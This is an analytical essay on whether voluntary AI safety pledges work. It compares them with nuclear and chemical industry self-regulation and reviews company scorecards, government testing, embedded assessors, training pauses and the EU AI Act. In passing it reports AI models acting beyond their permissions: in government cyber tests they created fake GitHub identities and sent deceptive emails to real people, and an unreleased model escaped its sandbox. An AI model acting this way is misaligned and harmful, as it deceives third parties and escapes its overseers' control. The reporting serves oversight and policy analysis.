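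INPO has no legal authority, but its inspections are demanding. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US plants, includes a section by INPO on how they work. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A full peer review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 experienced experts, who look at everything from maintenance to leadership and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO rates each plant from 1 to 5 and reports the rating to the utility's chief executive. It monitors weak plants more closely and helps them draw up a recovery plan. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

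The reports are confidential. INPO told GAO that publishing them would make utilities defensive and less candid with inspectors. But the public learns less as a result. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue its own public notice of a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

INPO's ratings have consequences even though they are confidential. INPO sends its reports to an insurer that the utilities sponsor, and insurers refer to its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

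NRC inspectors read INPO's reports but carry out their own inspections and do not base regulatory action on INPO's findings. As a last resort, INPO can go to the NRC. King and Lenox report that it has done so twice, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much less frequent, and Camacho notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at once, no outsiders are left for comparison. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout. INPO is probably the best example of industry self-regulation, but the evidence for its effect is of a weaker kind than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution.

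INPO is also struggling to recruit new reactor companies. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans to reduce NRC inspections. If INPO works partly because of the NRC's backing, using its success to justify fewer inspections is risky.

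### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

| | Responsible Care | 33/50 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public regulator** | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Ran the programme and inspected the companies | Licenses and inspects every plant |
| **Outside inspection** | None at first; later audits of management systems | Routine government inspections | Detailed inspections of how each plant performs |
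| **Cost of falling short** | Expulsion in theory | Possible loss of lighter inspection | Poor ratings, trouble with insurers and possible referral to the NRC |
| **Shared damage from one accident** | Serious harm to reputation | Little | Could threaten the whole industry |
| **Result** | No clear cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents | Probably a cut, of disputed size | Better performance, but no comparison group |

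The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by one of the researchers behind the first Responsible Care study, says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The more successful ones also tend to have third parties check compliance.

The European Union comes closest to meeting the first condition. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act, and signatories of the code of practice can expect lighter scrutiny, much as 33/50 participants seem to have received. The United States has no licensing system for frontier models, so its government has few inspections to relax in return for good behaviour. It also has no AI equivalent of the NRC to which an AI version of INPO could report a dangerous developer. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon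 oil spill, its co-chairman said that such a body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

Outside inspection of AI companies is growing, but some of it, such as the audits under the White House Accord, resembles audits that made no measurable difference in the chemical industry. An AI version of INPO's peer reviews would probably need engineers from one developer to examine another's models and security. Nuclear utilities could accept such reviews more easily because, as King and Lenox note, government regulation limited competition among them. AI developers compete fiercely, and Anthropic has redacted evidence from an outside assessment to avoid helping its competitors.

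Voluntary AI safety commitments mostly lack a serious sanction. Even a company expelled from an industry body could still sell its models. Insurance could in principle provide part of that sanction, but a developer doesn't need an insurer's approval to release a model, so this would probably take a law requiring cover.

AI companies share some of the damage from one another's accidents. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all, much as the Fukushima accident in Japan prompted Germany to give up nuclear power. There are also few frontier developers, which should make them easier to organise. But shared damage gives companies more reason to start a programme than to comply with it. Free riding remains a problem because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, as Lenox points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation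 of environmental externalities* (2004). An industry that fears for its reputation can also try to improve public opinion instead of reducing the danger. The Bhopal disaster hurt every chemical company, yet Responsible Care did not make its members cut pollution faster.

AI safety also lacks good measurements. Researchers could assess the chemical programmes only because a law made members and non-members report the same emissions. AI developers choose many of their own tests, and the catastrophes they promise to prevent are too rare to count. Nuclear meltdowns are also rare, so the nuclear industry tracks unplanned shutdowns instead. AI developers could similarly count how often their models enter outside systems without permission, but the figures would be comparable only if every developer looked equally hard for these incidents and counted them in the same way.

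## How pledges are checked, and what the checks have found

Because there are no common measurements, anyone checking whether an AI company has kept its pledges can use what the company publishes, tests it lets a government run, or assessments by outsiders it lets in. All three depend on the company's cooperation, but they reveal quite different things.

### Scoring companies on their own documents

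Wang and colleagues were the first to comprehensively check the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators, which were whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

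A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, which probably also lets a company choose a reading that suits it.

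The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
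|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the listed risks |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 got one point for belonging to a government consortium |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Helping outsiders report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio passed automatically |
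| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | The wording was too vague to judge well |
| Helping with major problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The 17% for model weights comes from the paper's summary. The figure in the detailed results is 23%, because Palantir has full marks there but zero in the summary.

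A zero can mean that the company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only the promise of public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. It would have a good reason for staying silent, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators. Others could presumably disclose as much without putting their weights at risk.

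Companies have less excuse for silence about their promise to help outsiders report flaws. The researchers scored this promise mainly by looking for rewards for finding flaws, which work only if people know about them. Eight companies have no visible reward programme that covers their AI systems, and the most likely explanation is that they don't have one.

High scores can mislead too. The average for marking content falls from 92% to 84% when only the eight companies that make images or audio are counted. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step and did not subtract points for contrary behaviour. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

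Companies grade themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce took credit for a reward programme without specifying that it covered AI. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it. Critics can use such a page to find what to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

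They make three recommendations for future pledges:

1. Commitments should be precise. Each should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
2. They should fit the company. Several signatories promised to protect model weights although they largely don't develop models.
3. The public should be able to verify them. For instance, each company could publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did about each promise.

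The White House Accord of 2026 is more precise about dates but worse on verification, since the public may never see the audits.

### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists these two companies separately because neither document quite fits the promise.

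The number of companies with a framework seems to have stopped growing. METR named the same 12 companies in December 2025, and Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026.

Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the signatories against every part of the promise and found that most had fallen short, including Meta, even though it has a framework.

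METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lets readers check the most demanding component, the promise to pause. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' frameworks include both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So at most six of the 20 signatories had put the whole promise into a framework by the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its general version of the promise.

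### Expert grades

A checklist doesn't distinguish an excellent evaluation from a barely adequate one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgment instead. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

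| Company | Overall grade | Signed in Seoul? | Published a framework? | Signed the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai | D− | Yes | No | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No | No public position |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes | Safety and security chapter only |
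| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No public position |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No | Yes |

Mistral came last in the index despite signing both texts, while Alibaba finished ahead of two Seoul signatories without signing either. This is strong evidence that signing is a poor guide to a company's conduct, especially since the index counts signing both texts in a company's favour. Publishing a framework is a somewhat better guide, since the top four companies all have one, but xAI has one too and ranked below them.

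The experts graded companies most harshly on preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

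The grades have limits. The institute writes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't try to assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It sent all nine companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, and five replied. Anthropic and Meta replied that they had substantially implemented their own safety frameworks, which may well be right, but the experts couldn't confirm it.

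Some indicators also measure something other than safety, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still test its models well. I would give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+, but turning an F into a good grade would take a very different set of priorities.

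### Late and missing reports

The best-known dispute over a specific promise concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made the model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 but published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said Google had not published a model card, the document in which it normally reports such tests, because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said Google had broken promises it made to the White House and in Seoul.

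Google later published a model card, but sixty British lawmakers still signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

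Google can reasonably argue that a late report still keeps its promise, because the White House text set no deadline for public reports on new models. The "experimental" label is a much weaker defence, because anyone could use the model and the label did not change the harm it could do. Whether Google finished its safety tests before the release matters more, and outsiders cannot tell without a report.

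OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, telling the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That is a fair answer under the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. It is less convincing under the July 2023 text, which applies to models better than those of that time and so could cover GPT-4.1, which was clearly better than the original GPT-4.

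Leading Chinese AI companies usually don't publish safety test results for their models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine models had results available by launch.

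Many of the models in that count came out before any company had made a pledge, and the companies may have tested them privately. Chinese rules also direct some safety information to the authorities rather than the public. Without a similar count for American companies, the figure can't show how much worse Chinese companies are. It does show that outsiders can learn little about most of their models from public documents.

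### Testing by agreement with a government

Google's reply to the lawmakers relied partly on tests whose results were not public when the model came out. A government tester can examine the model itself and find things the company missed or left out of its report.

In July 2026 the UK institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents.

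The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not necessarily see the same behaviour. Such access is valuable because safeguards can hide what a model would do without them, and someone who reads the company's documents or uses the public version has no way to check. The episode also shows that testing can itself be dangerous, and the institute is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring to its tests.

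In the United States, such testing began when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, direct access to their models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, they were the only two of the 16 companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements in May 2026.

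President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to turn this into a broader scheme. A developer can volunteer a model for government review up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no power to license models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests used to decide may be classified.

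On 4 August the leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting. The administration does not plan to publish it, so Nolan pieced together its contents from reports and people familiar with the discussions. It apparently covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but one source said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several officials run the review, rather than a single agency. Companies are supposed to hand over models that are nearly ready for launch.

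Reportedly, the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company has to limit its own employees' access. These requirements are more demanding than anything in the main joint pledges. Most checks before release don't address a company's internal use of the model. This has become a serious gap, because an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the hacking incidents earlier in the year.

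The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of these come from smaller American companies, and others are the Chinese models that most worry US officials. The exemption spares developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could choose to submit a model.

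In September, 28 groups asked the president to release the framework in a letter published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups range from Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually favours regulation, to Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes it. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security. But they argue that a framework only the largest companies have seen could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to read it before writing a law on the same subject.

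Others object to the arrangement itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

Thierer is wrong about the order, but has a point about how the government has behaved. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. The government later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for tests, and released it to the public on 9 July. After seeing a rival's product suspended within days of launch, a company may not feel free to refuse a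 voluntary review.

This probably makes companies more likely to cooperate, but it doesn't help the public check whether they have. Without the framework, an outsider can't tell whether a company should have submitted a particular model. If a model comes out after 30 days, the outsider also can't tell whether officials were satisfied or had objections the company ignored.

### Assessors inside the companies

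A tester can't learn from a finished model how the company made it, what its staff do with it before release, or whether anyone acts on a warning. Someone has to be inside the company to check these things.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

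The comparison with bank examiners overstates how binding the arrangement is. A bank has no choice about its examiners, but METR is at Anthropic under an agreement that no law requires the company to renew.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under a third arrangement, the Accord's six signatories must hire auditors by 31 December.

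| Check | What the checkers can see | Who decides whether to publish? | What can the company keep out? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring from documents | What the company has published | The scorers | Anything it chooses not to publish in the first place | The scorers or their funders |
| Government testing | Models that companies agree to share, sometimes without safeguards | The government | Depends on the agreement | Taxpayers |
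| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | METR | Narrow redactions | Mainly METR's donors |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Each assessor | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays | METR relies on donors; terms may differ for the others |
| Auditors under the Accord | The company's controls and whether they work as intended | The Accord requires no publication | Potentially the whole report | The company that hires them |

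The right to publish matters most here, because an assessor who finds a serious problem but can't disclose it has to rely on the company to fix it. METR's right to publish its work at Anthropic is the strongest in the table. But even a narrow power to redact can remove a great deal. After Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment, readers could see METR's conclusion but not the best reasons for it.

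The weakest point of the Accord's audits is that companies pay their auditors and can replace one they find too difficult. METR avoids this problem by taking money from donors instead of the developers it evaluates, but it still needs the developers' permission for access. It also now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and keeps the list of which companies have published a framework, which is a lot of checking to depend on one nonprofit.

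Inside access has already produced results that documents could not. METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. This is encouraging because OpenAI allowed METR to make the criticism publicly and then responded to it. It is still unclear whether a company would be as accommodating about a finding that threatened a major release.

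### Did the company act because of its pledge?

None of these checks can show whether a company acted differently because of its pledge. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to publish such reports. If it continued to publish them, it kept its promise, but it might have published them anyway.

The scores by Wang and colleagues can't show whether companies acted because of the commitments or would have done so anyway. The researchers searched for evidence from the start of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so some of the points may be for things that companies had already done. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its business already fitted the commitments better, not because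 it signed two months earlier.

Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign, as economists did for chemical plants, would not help much in measuring the effect of signing. Nearly all the leading American developers signed the early pledges. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Washington or Seoul, but they work under Chinese law and differ from OpenAI in so many other ways that a gap between their grades and OpenAI's is almost no evidence of that effect.

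Legal requirements now make it even harder to tell what the pledges have achieved. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Those improvements could easily be due to the law rather than to the Seoul commitments.

An assessor inside a company could in principle get a better idea of whether a pledge affected a decision by reading the discussions that led to it and seeing whether anyone mentioned the pledge. But the agreements with assessors cover the risks from models, not the company's motives. The six-month reports that Wang and colleagues propose would help to show what had changed since signing, though each company would still write its own account of what it would have done without the pledge. It would be better to have an outsider record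 what each company does before it signs, and again a year later.

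## Whether pledges have changed the course of AI development

A pledge might change a model's safeguards, its release date, or the pace of AI development overall. We would credit a pledge with a safeguard if there were evidence that the company built it because its policy required it, and preferably that companies without such a policy did not build one. We would credit a pledge with a delay if the model was otherwise ready and releasing it would have broken a written rule. The effect on the overall pace is the hardest to judge. A company can hold back a model without slowing the field if its researchers keep working or a rival releases a comparable model, so the evidence has to cover all the leading developers.

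### Safeguards on released models

Anthropic offers the best example of a pledge that changed a product. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, its safeguards for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic writes that it developed more accurate filters for dangerous content to comply with that standard.

This is Anthropic's own account, but it is plausible. Its tests had only failed to rule out the danger, and a company with no rule to meet could easily have treated that doubt as a reason to release the model without filters.

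ASL-3 also covers the security of model weights, but that same month Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect them against sophisticated insiders. The company seems to have improved its filters to meet the standard, but on security it also lowered the standard. Anthropic reports that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not hold at higher levels.

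Other companies copied the format of Anthropic's policy within months, but it is harder to show that they copied its safeguards. Anthropic writes that "some companies" now run classifiers for biological weapons much like its own, but it doesn't name them. Several developers found in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that their own models could help someone make such weapons, and a classifier is an obvious response to that risk even without a rival's example.

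### Delayed and restricted releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training several times in the second half of 2026. A pledge explains only some of this.

A pledge probably mattered most in the case of OpenAI's Astra. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). The worry was that Astra might find flaws unknown to a program's makers and write attacks on them by itself. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release.

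The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify, and it paused only some of the work. The framework therefore did not clearly require the pause, but it gave OpenAI a prepared reason to act on a suspicion. The delay was short, as Astra had launched by 11 September, five weeks after the announcement.

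OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, links the company's caution both to Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, or sealed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A company with no framework might well have done the same after such an incident.

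Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Mills and Sabin (2026). The company had earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Its current policy didn't require the pause, because the policy's two promises to delay depend on where its competitors stand.

The temporary restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 came from the US government, not from a pledge.

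The broadest restriction came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It will last until Anthropic judges that its filters against misuse have improved. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic could apparently still give a model to selected customers.

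Again, no clause in Anthropic's current policy clearly required this. The policy it dropped in February would have required it to wait if it thought its safeguards were inadequate, and in November it waited without that promise. This counts in favour of Anthropic's sincerity, and it also suggests that the written promise mattered less than both sides of the February argument had assumed. But a voluntary hold is easier to end than a promised one, because Anthropic would break no rule by lifting it early.

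### The calls for a slowdown

Until 2026, few people inside the leading companies had publicly called for slowing the whole field, as distinct from holding back one model. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

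Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists among the signatories Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of the company's co-founders, and OpenAI's head of safety. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company. The letter calls for the ability to slow down later, but signing it was not a pledge to do so.

Amodei went further in September, calling on the industry in an essay to slow AI development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two require governments.

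OpenAI was moving in the same direction. That month, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published a report titled *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement may be hard to reach.

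With his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

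As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait reflects a worry that AI systems could soon improve their successors faster than people can follow.

None of this shows that the field has slowed, and the best public measure suggests that it has sped up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A lower loss means a better model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes "remarkable acceleration" in that record over the past year or so. AI might have advanced even faster without any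 pledges, but there is no visible slowdown to attribute to them.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole field. Larsen and colleagues think it would be good but weaker than some alternatives, partly because companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict text badly, which could keep it within a loss limit even if it were extremely capable. A limit on pretraining loss would also miss any capabilities a model gains later in training.

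### What a six-week delay is worth

The AI Futures Project has tried to calculate how Anthropic's measures affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. The nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it is not a neutral judge of small steps. Its median estimate for the training delay is only two to three days, which Lifland (2026) considers slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

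The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only three days, mainly because the company delayed the training run but not its research. If its researchers find a more efficient training method in December, a run that begins in January can use it from the start, which a run begun in November could not. The January model should therefore be better than the November one would have been, which makes up for most of the lost time. Meanwhile, the researchers still have the company's existing models to help them.

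According to the same model, the 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up for years, because the delay happens once, while the wait applies to every new AI model and each wait holds back the research that leads to the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and also looked at the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

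| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay it causes | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

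The two columns agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are medians of very wide ranges. I trust the ranking of the measures more than any of the numbers. Even so, the numbers are far from what Amodei hoped for. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, while he wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

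*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a large share of one company's lead over its rivals but a tiny change in when the world gets dangerous AI. The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If it uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will be useful even if the capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Moving more than 100 people away from building models could also slow the company more than the late start does.

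One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects the pause may not be real, because Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages. Another replies that an insider would expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the original schedule.

### Does restraint spread?

Anthropic's leaders have argued on both sides of this question. When the company dropped its general promise to pause, according to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the problem described by the race model, in which the careful team loses. But the company also believes in a "race to the top", in which good practice at one developer pushes the others to match it.

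Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but examples do sometimes spread. OpenAI brought in outside assessors a month after Anthropic did. Anthropic has also followed OpenAI. After Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's, "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

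Companies give up fairly little by adopting these practices. Pauses are a harder test, and no company that paused in 2026 gave a rival's pause as a reason. Still, short pauses don't seem to have given anyone the lead. Within five weeks of its August announcement, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was so high. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively, but pauses of a few weeks have so far done less harm than the race argument would suggest, and nobody has tried a long one.

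Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. Amodei partly agrees, conceding that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks the leading company has the most influence over the others' standards. He accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, though a less powerful one. His strategy therefore depends on the extra influence being worth the extra speed. Nobody has measured either, and Anthropic's record doesn't settle the question, because the company has both spread safety frameworks and helped to advance frontier AI.

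Even if every American developer paused, Chinese developers could continue. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Without China's cooperation, even one year of his "extra year or two" would therefore probably use up the whole lead.

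## What binding law requires, and how it differs from a pledge

The European Union and a few American states now require some of what AI companies used only to promise, though no law made Anthropic pause its new releases. The laws rely heavily on the companies' own policies, so many of the duties resemble those earlier promises. The bigger change is that a public authority can demand an explanation from a company and seek a penalty if it breaks the rules.

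### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Any company that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from some of these duties.

The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can add a model below that threshold to the tier, and a company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier despite exceeding the threshold.

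A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Article 55 of the Act then requires it to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- give the model and its hardware adequate protection against cyberattack.

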